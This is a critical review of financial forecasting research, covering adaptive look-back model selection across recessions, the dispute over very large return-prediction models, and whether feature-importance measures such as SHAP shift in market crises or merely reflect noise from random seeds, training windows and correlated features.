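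### Results from 1990 to 2016

Capponi and colleagues compare ATOMS with five other methods. Three select from the same candidate models as ATOMS but use a fixed look-back of 32 months, 128 months or the whole record. The fourth uses cross-validation on the last 36 months, and the fifth is a regime-switching regression of the kind Hamilton introduced. The table shows the average out-of-sample R² across the 17 industries, measured against a forecast of zero, from the August 2026 version of the paper.

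| Period | ATOMS | Best rival | Look-back of best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1990 – November 2016 | 0.049 | 0.043 | Whole record |
| June – October 1990 | 0.027 | 0.009 | 32 months |
| May – October 2001 | 0.125 | 0.123 | 128 months |
| November 2007 – June 2009 | 0.041 | 0.039 | Whole record |

Over the full period, ATOMS beats the best fixed look-back by 14%. For 2001, the paper's text compares ATOMS with the whole-record alternative, which scored 0.117, but the 128-month look-back did better in the paper's table, with 0.123.

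The best evidence for adapting is in the table's last column. A different fixed look-back was best in each recession, and nobody could have known in advance which one. ATOMS matched or slightly beat the best of them every time. But its lead over the best rival was only 0.002 in both 2001 and 2007–09, and the table gives no margins of error. Compared with always using the whole record, ATOMS gained 0.008 in 2001 and 0.002 in 2007–09.

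The recession periods are also short, totaling 31 of 323 months, and they do not quite match the NBER's dates. The NBER dates the first recession from July 1990 to March 1991, so the period in the table leaves out its last five months.

ATOMS's lead is largest in 1990, but there is some doubt about why. Capponi and colleagues attribute it to the oil shock of August 1990, but by October ATOMS had only about eight validation days from after the shock. ATOMS may instead have gained by ignoring the stock market crash of October 1987. The rival with a 32-month look-back left out only the oldest one to five months of the record, which began in September 1987, yet it scored 0.009, while the rival that used the whole record scored −0.031. From July 1990 on, the omitted months included October 1987, so much of the difference between the two scores may depend on whether the crash counted in the choice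 of model.

The regime-switching model had the worst score, −0.026 over the full period and −0.441 in 1990. It was the only method that tried to diagnose regimes, and it had some success, since the states it inferred were significantly correlated with the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility. Forecasting was harder because, with two states and 129 features, the model had to estimate 260 regression coefficients from the roughly 690 days of data it had in June 1990. Capponi and colleagues give the short record as a possible reason for the 1990 result, and attribute the generally weak performance to the model's fixed linear form within each state. A regime-switching model with fewer features or penalised coefficients would be a fairer test of whether diagnosing regimes improves forecasts.

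To measure what the forecasts are worth to an investor, Capponi and colleagues build a portfolio that weighs expected returns against risk. Its average monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.33 with ATOMS and 0.30 with the best fixed look-back. In a simpler portfolio, which holds an equal amount of every industry and uses the forecasts only to decide whether to buy or short each one, ATOMS is only slightly ahead, at 0.359 versus 0.354 for the 32-month look-back. During the financial crisis, ATOMS came third among the forecasting methods, behind two fixed look-backs.

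Both calculations subtract trading costs, but the assumed costs are close to zero. The formula divides 4 basis points (0.04%) by 252 trading days and charges the result, about 0.016 basis points, per unit of turnover. The first portfolio trades almost twelve times its capital every month, so a cost of 2 basis points per unit would reduce its return by about 0.24 percentage points a month. The low assumed cost matters less for the comparison with the fixed look-backs, which all trade more than ATOMS does.

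The data end in November 2016, before the pandemic, the inflation of 2022 and the AI boom, so the results show how the procedure handled three recessions of a kind economists had already studied at length.

### Very large models and one year of data

ATOMS treats complex models as a risk when conditions change quickly, but *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) argues in their favor. It proves, under its assumptions, that models with fewer parameters than observations severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. A discussion paper of the same study, with the same title, credits the gains largely to the models' "remarkable ability to predict recessions". If that is right, an investor could handle regime changes with one sufficiently large model.

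*Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) describes the most striking version. The method turns 15 variables, mostly interest rates, valuation ratios and similar measures, into 12,000 features. Each pair of features is the sine and cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the variables. A regression then fits these features to the last 12 months of returns. With 12,000 coefficients and 12 observations, infinitely many solutions fit perfectly, and the method uses the one with the smallest coefficients. The analyst refits the model every month, so within a year of a regime ending, none of its data remain in the fit.

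Nagel argues that this model learns almost nothing from its training data. Whenever a regression of this kind has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window. The weights depend only on how similar the features are today to their values in each past month. With thousands of random features, the similarity between two months is approximately

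similarity = exp(−γ²d²/2)

where d is the distance between the original 15 variables in the two months and γ is a number that the analyst chooses.

Suppose a model is trained on only the last two months. In a calm market, today's similarity might be 0.6 to last month and 0.5 to the month before, with a similarity of 0.6 between those two months. The regression formula then gives last month's return a weight of 0.47 and the earlier one 0.22. In a turbulent market, the variables move further each month, so the similarities are lower. If they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, the weights fall to 0.19 and 0.06. With returns of 2% last month and 1% the month before, the forecast is 1.16% in the calm market and 0.44% in the turbulent one.

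The model therefore forecasts that recent returns will continue, and it takes smaller positions when the variables become volatile. Nagel calls this a volatility-timed momentum strategy. It tends to leave the stock market before recessions because volatility rises, even though the model has learned nothing about recessions from the last 12 months of data.

Nagel tests this explanation in two ways. First, he adds an artificial component to the returns so that gains tend to reverse. A model that learned from its data would bet on reversals, but this one still bets on momentum and loses money after adjusting for risk. Second, he scrambles the variables so that they lose most of their predictive content but keep their persistence and their changes in volatility. The strategy still earns nearly the same abnormal return. These tests are strong evidence against the claim that a one-year window is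 enough to learn from. They are weaker evidence about long windows because, as Nagel acknowledges, the same method would then search decades of history for months that resemble the present.

Nagel also summarises other objections. Jonathan Berk pointed out that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 sets of random features, so no investor could have earned them. Daniel Buncic found that larger models no longer do better when the forecasts are averaged over those sets before measuring performance. Bryan Kelly and Semyon Malamud replied that an average of many small models is itself a complex model. *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (Malamud and Kelly, 2025) maintains that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings, and distinguishes a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity. The distinction matters here because a model with 12,000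 coefficients that amounts to a weighted average of 12 returns is not complex in any useful sense.

The dispute bears on regime changes through the work of Coqueret and Laguerre (2025), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*. "Posterior drift" is another name for concept shift. They derive the expected error of a large linear model when the true coefficients change from β_old in training to β_new afterwards. If c is the number of features per observation, c is greater than 1, and the model omits no relevant features, the excess error approaches

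σ²/(c − 1) + (1/c) · ‖β_new − β_old‖² + (1 − 1/c) · ‖β_new‖²

The first term is the effect of noise with variance σ². The second is the error caused by the concept shift, and the third is the signal that the model fails to capture. The formula assumes independent features with equal variances.

A forecast of zero would have an excess error of ‖β_new‖². With 12,000 features and 12 observations, c is 1,000, so the third term is 99.9% of that amount and the other two are tiny unless noise or drift is very large. A concept shift barely hurts such a model because it has learned so little. By the same formula, the model beats a zero forecast only if the new signal, minus the penalty for the shift, is larger than the noise. In monthly stock returns the signal is far weaker than the noise. A forecast that is poor by this measure can still make money if it correctly signals when to hold more stocks,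 so the formula doesn't refute the trading results.

Those results vary widely over time. Coqueret and Laguerre repeated the original trading strategy over several 15-year periods. With the original γ, it earned an average of 7% a month from 2005 to 2019 but only 0.5% from 1975 to 1989, compared with 4% over the full sample. Larger values of γ gave more consistent returns, but the average fell towards zero. This fits Nagel's account, because a larger γ reduces every similarity and so shrinks the positions.

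Shrinking the forecasts is a more promising way to prepare for a regime change. In *Is sophistication a panacea?*, Laguerre (2026) studies the same type of model with a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. For each penalty size, Laguerre derives the minimum signal-to-noise ratio at which the model beats a forecast of zero. Concept shift always raises this minimum, but a large enough penalty lowers it again, unless the model can't beat zero at any signal strength. An analyst can therefore estimate the usual signal strength and choose a penalty with which the model would still beat a forecast of zero if the signal weakened.

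The table gives the extra squared error that this protection adds in a model with one feature and no estimation error. The values are multiples of the original signal's variance.

| New effect of the feature | Full forecast | Forecast shrunk by half | Forecast of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Half as strong | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| None | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reversed | 4 | 2.25 | 1 |

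Shrinkage starts reducing the damage on the first day of the new regime, even if the analyst hasn't detected the change, but it makes forecasts worse in every month when the relation holds. Laguerre also finds that when the signal is weaker after training, the harm grows with the number of random features, which is a reason to doubt that larger models are safer in a changing market.

### Tuning across several regimes at once

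A related idea is to choose settings that have worked in several different markets. *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading* (Le Grice, 2026) applies this idea to daily forecasts for about 300 large US companies. The models predict which stocks will be in the top or bottom tenth the next day. The portfolio buys the stocks most likely to be in the top tenth and sells short those most likely to be in the bottom tenth.

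Le Grice chooses the settings by testing each configuration on 2022, 2023 and 2024, always training on the earlier years. The S&P 500 lost 19% in 2022 and gained about 25% in each of the other two years. A configuration's score rises with its average return and Sharpe ratio and falls with its largest losses. A negative return in any year also lowers the score, and a loss of more than 20% in one year practically rules the configuration out, so a very good year cannot make up for a very bad one.

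Le Grice then retrained the chosen configurations on 2015–2024 and tested them on 2025. A combination of boosted trees and a neural network called TabNet returned 51%, compared with 18% for the S&P 500, and had a Sharpe ratio of 2.44. Almost none of the return came from movements in the overall market.

These results do not show that tuning across regimes was responsible, because the study, as Le Grice acknowledges, has no comparison with models tuned on a single regime. Good results in all three validation years also did not guarantee success. Another neural network, FT-Transformer, made money in each of those years but returned only 3% in 2025.

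Luck also appears to have contributed to the 51% return. The same combination had averaged 12% a year in validation. When Le Grice added random noise equal to 5% of each feature's standard deviation, the return fell to 25%. With twice as much noise it rose to 34%, and with four times as much it fell to 3%. A stable advantage should decline more smoothly. After accounting for market exposure, the combination's return had a p-value of 0.011, but the combination was the best of six strategies, and a simple correction for six tests raises the p-value to 0.066.

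As evidence of stability, Le Grice reports that the share of correct picks stayed between 23% and 27% in every quarter of 2025, when random picks would score 10%. But a logistic regression with a similar share of correct predictions lost 6% that year. The list of companies is also biased, because it consists of S&P 500 members at the end of the period and leaves out those that did badly enough to drop out.

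Even with better testing, settings tuned across regimes can only reflect the regimes in the validation years, and those three consecutive years contain no financial crisis or pandemic. ATOMS at least revises its choice every month.

### Late switches and missing features

A procedure that chooses models by their past errors drops a model only after it has done badly. Suppose that, in the earlier comparison between the forest and the ridge regression, the forest has been better by 2 units a month for years, and a regime change then makes the ridge regression better by 3 units. With the same noise as before, and if every average equals its expected value, ATOMS needs five months of data from the new regime before it switches. A fixed look-back of 32 months would need 13 months, and one of 128 months would need 52.

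The adaptive look-back greatly shortens the delay in this example, but five months is still more than half the length of the 1990–91 recession. A one-month look-back would switch after one month, though in calm times noise would often make it choose the worse model. The delay is longer when outcomes arrive late, as with one-year default forecasts.

The result of the tournament does not explain what happened either. If a ridge regression replaces a forest, the relation between features and returns may have changed, or recent data may be too scarce for a forest. The chosen look-back is a hint, since it shortens when the performance gap between two models has changed. But the gap can change because one model got worse or the other got better, and in either case the look-back does not identify which feature was involved.

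A supporter of this approach can reply that an investor profits from smaller errors, not from explanations. That is a good answer if one of the candidates suits the new regime, but if none does, choosing among them again will not help. For example, if the missing debt service ratio explains the false recession alarm for 2024, every candidate that uses only the yield-curve slope and the short-term interest rate has the same gap, whichever window it trains on. Adding debt to the candidates would be easy, but someone first has to suspect that it matters.

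During a temporary disruption, such as the forced sales of August 2007, a procedure that reacts quickly may switch models just before prices recover. ATOMS has some protection because it requires the disagreement between look-backs to exceed the noise, but a large enough sale would cause that much disagreement.

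## Whether feature importance shifts in recessions and crises

Studies that compare feature importance across market regimes usually find that it changes, in some cases severalfold, but they rarely establish why. In a frozen model, importance changes only when the features change. If the analyst refits the model for each regime, importance can also change because the relation between features and outcome has changed, or because fitting the model to different data can give different results.

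### Real-estate trusts from 1991 to 2022

The study that covers the most recessions is *Dynamics of REIT Returns and Volatility* (Jenett, Nagl and colleagues, 2026). Real estate investment trusts (REITs) are companies that own property and pass most of their income on to shareholders. Jenett and colleagues modelled the returns and volatility of American REITs with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, and used SHAP to identify the features behind each.

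No single feature dominated throughout. Over the three decades, macroeconomic indicators generally became less important and the REITs' own characteristics more important. Economic shocks caused large deviations from these long-run patterns. According to Kim and colleagues, who cite the study, importance changed across the regimes of the global financial crisis, low interest rates and the COVID-19 pandemic. The features that drove returns and those that drove volatility were also more closely correlated in uncertain times than in stable ones.

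This is good evidence that feature importance shifts in crises, since the years studied include three complete American recessions. It is weaker evidence that REITs began to respond differently to the economy, because SHAP values can shift a lot even when that response stays the same, as the period of low interest rates illustrates.

Suppose a model adds 0.1 percentage points to its forecast for each percentage point of the interest rate, and the rate averages 3% in the training data. If the rate then stays at 0.1% for years, the rate's SHAP value is −0.29 every month. Its importance, the absolute value, stays at 0.29, even though a constant rate cannot explain why returns differ from month to month. If the central bank cuts the rate from 5% to 1% in a crisis, importance falls to zero when the rate passes 3%, halfway through the cut.

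An analyst who refits the model on a five-year rolling window would get a different result. Once interest rates have stayed at 0.1% for five years, the window contains almost no variation from which to estimate their effect, so their importance is close to zero. The same low-rate period can therefore raise or lower the importance of interest rates, depending on how the analyst fits the model.

### Calm and turbulent markets

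Other studies sort days by volatility instead of by historical episode. In *RegimeFolio*, Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2025) forecast the daily returns of 34 large American companies from 2020 to 2024. They compared each day's VIX with its values over the previous 252 trading days and classed the day as low, medium or high volatility, with cut-offs that averaged 17.8 and 23.1. They trained separate random forests and boosted trees for each combination of regime and industry sector. The table shows each feature group's share of importance, based on SHAP values.

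| Feature group | Low volatility | Medium volatility | High volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 8.9% | 23.4% | 45.6% |
| Momentum | 34.2% | 19.8% | 8.7% |
| Fundamental ratios | 23.4% | 18.9% | 17.8% |
| Reversion to the mean | 15.6% | 26.7% | 14.5% |
| Industry sector | 17.9% | 11.2% | 13.4% |

Momentum's share of feature importance falls by three quarters when markets move from low to high volatility, while the share of volatility measures rises fivefold. Zhang and colleagues consider this shift economically logical because trends persist in calm markets and risk matters most in a crisis.

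The same pattern could appear even if returns responded to the features identically in both regimes. Suppose each point of the VIX always adds 0.01 percentage points to the next day's expected return, and the VIX is typically 2 points from its regime's average in calm markets and 10 points in turbulent markets. Its importance is then 0.02 in calm markets and 0.10 in turbulent markets. If momentum's importance is 0.06 in both, the VIX's share of total importance rises from 25% to 63% and momentum's falls from 75% to 38%.

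Zhang and colleagues standardise the features within each regime, but their figures still cannot show whether the relation changed. The standard deviation of the VIX is five times larger in the turbulent regime, so the effect of one standard deviation is also five times larger, even though the effect of one point is the same.

The figures themselves are also open to doubt. Fundamental ratios receive about a fifth of the importance, but they are missing from the paper's description of its features, which lists technical indicators, momentum, the VIX and a credit spread. The paper also reports exactly 420 days in each regime. Cut-offs based on the whole sample would produce equal groups automatically, but cut-offs updated daily would do so only by coincidence, so at least part of the analysis may have used hindsight.

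Zhang and colleagues report four significance tests of their portfolio's performance but none of the differences in feature importance between regimes. The effective sample is also smaller than 420 days per regime suggests, because turbulent days come in clusters and the five years contain two major market falls, in early 2020 and in 2022.

*KASPER* (Oad, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to sort the days from 2018 to 2023 into three regimes while it learns to predict the next day's return, rather than defining the regimes in advance. The training objective includes terms meant to keep the regimes distinct, so some difference between them is by design.

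Even so, the gap between the day's opening and closing prices is the leading feature in all three regimes, accounting for 88.9%, 83.6% and 89.4% of the total contribution. The differences are in the minor features, such as momentum, which contributes 3.1% in the first regime and 7.0% in the second. The day's high–low range contributes at most 4.9% in any regime, although the paper's introduction gives the example of it dominating in falling markets.

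A second calculation in the same paper gives a different result. The Shapley value of the open–close gap is 0.016 in the first regime, not far above the 0.011 of the high–low range, and rises to 0.083 in the third. If the stated margins of ±0.014 and ±0.021 are independent standard errors, that rise is about 2.7 times its standard error. But each regime contains both rising and falling days, and neutral days are the largest group in all three, so the regimes do not correspond to rising and falling markets.

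The model's reported accuracy is a more serious concern. Oad and colleagues report an R² of 0.895 for daily returns and a Sharpe ratio of 12. By Campbell and Thompson's reasoning, a score this high is far more likely to come from a mistake in the test than from a real discovery. One possible mistake is that the open–close gap came from the same day the model was predicting. The gap would then contain most of the return being predicted, which would explain why it ranks first in every regime. The paper also suggests that changes in importance could give early warning of market shifts but does not test this.

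In its case study of the S&P 500, *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) defines regimes by the next day's return. It calls the market stable if that return is smaller than 0.2% in either direction, and compares a stable case with one that preceded a sharp fall. Nobody could know on the day of the forecast which regime applied. Sorting by outcome can also create a difference in importance by itself. If a model has any skill, large returns tend to follow large forecasts, and large forecasts have large SHAP values. The days before big moves would then show higher importance even if the market had only one regime. The comparison also uses only one window of data for each regime, so it illustrates the method but is not evidence about markets.

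### Singapore's economy before and after the pandemic

In *Opening the Black Box*, Attolico (2025) compared several kinds of model through the same crisis. The models nowcast Singapore's GDP growth, meaning they estimate growth in the current quarter before the official figure appears. They used about 70 variables, with data from 1990, and their nowcasts run from the start of 2017 to mid-2023. Attolico refitted every model each quarter on an expanding window.

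The table shows average importance before, during and after 2020, with the width of the 95% confidence interval in brackets. Each type of model has its own measure of importance, so the figures are comparable across a row but not down a column. Partial least squares is a regression on a few weighted combinations of the features.

| Model and feature | 2017–2019 | 2020 | 2021 to mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
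| Random forest, air cargo | 0.093 (0.070) | 0.117 (0.098) | 0.405 (0.254) |
| Random forest, industrial production | 0.262 (0.383) | 0.154 (0.064) | 0.208 (0.109) |
| Boosted trees, air cargo | 0.084 (0.073) | 0.095 (0.063) | 0.112 (0.085) |
| Partial least squares, air passenger arrivals | 1.455 (0.028) | 1.872 (0.984) | 2.917 (0.680) |
| Recurrent neural network, industrial production | 0.653 (0.473) | 0.590 (0.434) | 0.722 (0.200) |

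Air cargo became more than four times as important in the random forest. If the intervals are symmetric, they run from about 0.06 to 0.13 before the pandemic and from 0.28 to 0.53 afterwards, so they do not overlap. Neither do the intervals for air passenger arrivals. These are the clearest shifts in any of the studies, although Attolico calculates a separate interval for each period and does not test the difference between periods.

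Feature importance changed much less in the other models in the table. The importance of air cargo rose by a third in the boosted trees, which used the same data, and that rise is well within the margin of error. Attolico also charts the importance of industrial production in the neural network by quarter and sees a reaction to the pandemic, but the averages for the three periods differ by less than the width of their intervals. A change in the economy should have affected all the models, so a fourfold rise in one and a small rise in another suggest that the type of model matters as much as the regime.

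The largest shifts came after 2020, not during it, because a model can learn from a crisis quarter only once that quarter is in its training data. Since the training window is expanding, the four quarters of 2020 then stay in it permanently, so high importance in 2023 may still reflect what happened in 2020.

A few extreme quarters can have a large effect on a random forest's importance scores, which measure how much each feature reduces squared error in the training data. Suppose growth in 120 ordinary quarters has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which gives a total squared deviation of 480. One quarter with growth 14 points below average adds 196, or 29% of the new total. If the trees use air cargo to separate that quarter from the rest, nearly all of the 196 counts toward air cargo's score, even though the relation between cargo and growth may not have changed.

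The change in the lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, may have a more mundane explanation. Before the pandemic, its largest coefficients were 3.10 on the change in employee compensation and −3.08 on the change in unit labour cost. Afterwards, neither was among the ten largest, and the coefficient on industrial production had risen from 0.76 to 1.17. Unit labour cost is compensation divided by output, so growth in compensation minus growth in unit labour cost is roughly growth in output, which is what the model has to estimate. The lasso may have switched from reconstructing GDP from its own components to estimating it from industrial production. If so, we would learn little about how Singapore's economy works from this large change in importance.

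The models whose feature importance shifted most were not consistently more or less accurate than the others. Attolico used a statistical procedure to select the models whose accuracy was indistinguishable from the best. The procedure excluded both the random forest and the boosted trees, although feature importance had shifted in only one of them. It kept partial least squares and the recurrent network.

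### UK inflation before and after 2020

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, measure how much a feature improves the forecasts, whereas the studies discussed so far measure how much it affects them. They use the tens of thousands of individual prices that British statisticians collect each month to calculate, for each category of goods, the monthly share of prices that stayed the same and the distribution of the price changes. They then forecast inflation 1 to 24 months ahead from these statistics, using boosted trees refitted on rolling windows.

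Chen and colleagues combine this forecast with two others, one based on past inflation and one on macroeconomic data, and give more weight to whichever has done best recently. They divide the features into five groups and repeat this with every combination of groups. A group's Shapley value is its average effect on the mean absolute error, as a percentage of the error of the two other forecasts combined. A positive value means the group made the combined forecast more accurate.

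| Feature group | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unchanged prices | +0.09 | −0.12 |
| Mean and middle of the price changes | −0.78 | +0.68 |
| Largest price increases (top three deciles) | −0.20 | +0.77 |
| Bottom three deciles of the price changes | +0.26 | +0.53 |
| Month of the year | +0.24 | +1.04 |
| Total | −0.40 | +2.91 |

The share of unchanged prices went from helping the forecasts to hurting them, but the effects are tiny. If the other two forecasts together were wrong by 0.3 percentage points on average, a contribution of −0.12% would add less than 0.0004 points to the error. Chen and colleagues describe the contribution as essentially zero. That contribution is also an average over 24 forecast horizons, and after 2020 the share of unchanged prices hurt the short-range forecasts and helped the longest-range ones.

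The other sign changes were larger and in the opposite direction. The mean and middle of the price changes made forecasts worse before 2020 and better afterwards, a swing of 1.5 percentage points. Part of the general increase may come from the weights, since the average weight on the price-based forecast at the six-month horizon rose from 0.21 to 0.41. But a larger weight magnifies a contribution and would not normally reverse its sign.

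Chen and colleagues found that adding the price data did not significantly improve the combined forecast before 2020 (p = 0.548) but clearly did afterwards (p = 0.001). They did not test the individual contributions of the five groups or calculate confidence intervals for them, so the reversal for unchanged prices could easily be chance.

Their other test avoids choosing the dates with hindsight. It searches every interval of 6 to 12 months, at all 24 horizons, for a period in which one forecast beat another, and adjusts its p-value for the 34,776 combinations searched. It found that the price-based forecast had at times beaten the one based on past inflation (p = 0.041). A similar search could look for periods in which a feature's contribution changed, but Chen and colleagues use theirs only to compare whole forecasts.

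These contributions depend on realised inflation, so they respond to changes in the relation as well as in the inputs, but they do not show which of the two made price data useful after 2020. Chen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Macroeconomic data may have missed some shocks that moved inflation, such as disruptions at particular companies or sectors. Or the link between past shocks and companies' pricing may have been unstable, for example because policy changed, or too hard to estimate from a short record with few large shocks. They expect both problems to matter more after large shocks, when inflation becomes more sensitive to the details of companies' pricing. An unstable link would be a changed relation, but missed shocks or a lack of data could make price data useful even if the relation had not changed.

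### Two models whose importance barely changed

Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, found that feature importance barely changed when a model was kept fixed. Tiwari trained boosted trees to predict which borrowers would default, using 1.1 million loans that the online lender Lending Club issued between 2007 and 2016, then scored loans from 2017 and 2018 without refitting the model. The importance rankings of its 18 features in those two years had a correlation of 0.996.

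Assuming no ties, a correlation of 0.9959 across 18 features means that exactly two pairs of neighbours swapped places. The two years' top fives and top fifteens contained the same features, but their top tens shared only nine, so one swap was between tenth and eleventh place.

The inputs moved much more. Tiwari measures their drift with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of observations in each range of values:

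PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The index relative to the training data rose from 0.097 in 2017 to 0.331 in 2018 for credit utilisation, the share of available credit that a borrower is using. If borrowers were grouped into only two ranges, split at the old median, a value of 0.33 would mean that the share above that median had moved from 50% to about 77% or 23%. For the interest rate, the model's most important feature, the index rose from 0.074 to 0.153.

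The model ranked borrowers by risk about equally well in both years, with an AUC of 0.709 in 2017 and 0.711 in 2018. An input monitor would probably have raised an alarm over credit utilisation, since banks often treat an index above 0.25 as a major shift. A monitor of importance rankings would not have raised one, which was the better response in this case. This result supports the claim that attributions filter out harmless changes in the inputs.

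This comparison can't show whether feature importance shifts in a recession, because both years were part of the same expansion. Rankings can also miss large changes, since a feature can gain or lose importance without changing rank. The correlation's p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ is strong evidence that the two rankings are related, but that is expected of one model in consecutive years. The study also includes only loans that had already ended in repayment or default. The 2018 loans had had less time to do either, so some of the drift may reflect which loans finished early rather than a change in the borrowers.

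The other null result comes from *Predicting Market Troughs*, in which the features had nearly the same importance in both halves of the test period. The model is a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest boundary between two groups. It uses more than 200 features, many from options and futures markets, to recognise days on which the S&P 500 is at a low.

This is weak evidence of stability in a crisis. The sample, from April 2013 to June 2025, contains only seven troughs, so each half of a test period can include at most a few. The halves are also split by date rather than by regime. A model of market lows might depend on the same signs of panic in every sell-off, even if a model of ordinary returns changed completely.

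The paper discloses that it labels troughs with hindsight. An algorithm identifies a trough only after later prices have confirmed it, and the analysis used prices up to 12 August 2025 to label a sample that ends in June. Each day's features use only past data, so the model could run in real time. But an analyst could not have sorted the most recent days into troughs and ordinary days to compare feature importance between them.

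### Changed inputs or a changed relation

The cause of a shift in feature importance is clear only for the frozen models, Kim and colleagues' stock model and Tiwari's credit model. Because these models did not change, any shift must come from their inputs.

The studies that refit their models cannot separate the two causes, but they could do so simply by also applying each regime's model to the other regime's data. Suppose a feature's coefficient is 0.01 in calm markets and 0.02 in a crisis, and its average distance from the mean is 2 in calm markets and 10 in the crisis.

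| | Calm data | Crisis data |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted in calm markets | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Model fitted in the crisis | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Importance rises from 0.02 to 0.20. Changing the data before the coefficient adds 0.08, and changing it after adds 0.16, so the inputs contribute 0.12 on average. The new coefficient contributes the remaining 0.06. Zhang and colleagues, Attolico, and Chen and colleagues all fitted the models needed for such a table, but they report only the equivalent of its top left and bottom right cells. Even with all four cells, the part attributed to the new coefficient would include estimation noise as well as any real change in the relation.

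None of the three studies tests whether the change in importance is larger than chance would produce. They also cover few crises. The Singapore and UK studies each compare the years before 2020 with the pandemic and its aftermath, using a dividing line chosen in hindsight. This is enough to show that importance can shift in a crisis, but not that crises have a typical pattern that analysts could learn to recognise. Air travel became a better indicator of Singapore's economy after a pandemic that closed borders, and there is little reason to expect the same after a banking crisis.

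## Whether a shift in importance can be told from noise

Feature importance changes almost every time a model is retrained, even if the market stays the same. An analyst who sees momentum's share of total importance rise from 20% to 26% in a month needs to know how often chance alone produces a rise that large, but studies that compare importance across regimes rarely report this. Random seeds, the training sample, correlated features, the choice of background data and data revisions can all change importance, sometimes by more than a crisis appears to.

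### Random seeds and training data

Many training programs use random numbers, for instance to choose which rows and features each decision tree may use. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models with the same settings but different random seeds on the records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts. All the models predicted default about equally well, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781.

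The most important of the 79 features, the credit limit, ranked first in 96 of the 100 models and second in the other four. But one feature in the middle of the ranking took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Overall agreement was still very high, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.98 between pairs of models, because most features barely moved. A high overall correlation therefore does not guarantee that an individual feature's rank is stable.

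The top of the ranking can also be unstable. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares models trained with 20 different seeds on 47 features. It measures the overlap between two models' five most important features on a scale where 1 means identical sets and 0.67 means four shared features. The overlap averaged 0.80 for boosted trees but 0.38 for a simple neural network, so two networks typically shared two or three of their top five.

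Fixing the seed removes this source of noise, but each monthly refit also changes the training rows, which adds another. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, tested both sources on a breast tumour dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They called a pair unstable if its order of importance reversed in more than 10% of models. Changing only the seed made 67 pairs unstable, and changing only which 80% of the rows the model trained on made 45 unstable.

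The length of the training window matters too. In *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments*, Rech, Musa and colleagues (2025) predicted which Chinese companies would be in financial distress in 2023. They trained each type of model on 14 windows, from 2009–2022 down to 2022 alone. The features were five accounting ratios and several measures of how much a company used or discussed AI. They measured feature importance on the same companies in the same year for every model, so events in 2023 could not explain differences in importance between models.

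The accounting ratios mattered most in every window, but the AI measures became more important as the window shortened to the most recent years. Frequent mentions of AI in management's discussion of results did not clearly raise or lower predicted distress in a medium-length window, but mostly raised it in the 2021–2022 window. In the window covering only 2022, the importance of many features jumped and accuracy was lowest. The full dataset has only about 60 distressed companies a year, so a one-year window contains few examples.

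Not all of this movement is noise. Few companies mentioned AI before 2015, and AI's relation to distress may have changed since then. But an analyst who shortened the window in 2023 would have seen the AI measures gain importance that year, even if the relation had changed long before.

### Correlated features

When two features are nearly identical, a model can divide the credit between them in many ways without much effect on its forecasts. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.98, and the true relation is y = x₁ + x₂ + noise. The table shows other ways to split the coefficients' sum of 2. The importance values are calculated for normally distributed features and SHAP software that ignores correlation. The last column gives the variance of the difference between the new and original predictions, as a share of the original predictions'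 variance.

| Coefficients on x₁ and x₂ | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ | Change in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 and 0 | 1.60 | 0 | 1% |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 1.60 | 1% |
| 3 and −1 | 2.39 | 0.80 | 4% |

Moving from the second row to the third makes the only important feature irrelevant, yet the predictions stay almost the same. Return data aren't precise enough to show which row is right. With fifty years of monthly data and an R² of 0.5%, an ordinary regression gives a standard error of about 1.15 for the sum of the coefficients, but about 5.8 for each coefficient.

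Other kinds of model split the credit differently. A ridge penalty favours an even split, while the lasso tends to select one feature and drop the other. According to Caraker and colleagues, whichever feature the first tree happens to use in a boosted model keeps an advantage in later trees, whereas a random forest approaches an even split as the number of trees grows.

Caraker and colleagues also prove that if equally good models put two features in opposite orders, no ranking can order all the features, agree with every model it describes and stay the same after retraining. In their data, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected if their order were random.

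Financial models often have such pairs because analysts calculate several features from one price series. In a test with artificial time series, a series and its five-period average had a correlation of 0.996 and a flip rate of 51%. However, correlation alone does not make a pair unstable. On a set of Lending Club loans, Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs among the correlated features, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

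Averaging importance over refits reduces the noise, but it may take many refits. If one model puts two features in the wrong order with probability Φ(−s), an average of M models does so with probability Φ(−s√M). Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and s is the gap between the features' average importances divided by the gap's standard deviation across refits. For the most unstable tumour pair, one model's flip rate was 45%, which implies that s is 0.13 and that lowering the rate to 5% takes about 160 models. Caraker and colleagues report a rate of zero with 50 models, but they trained only 50, so every average of 50 may have been the same average.

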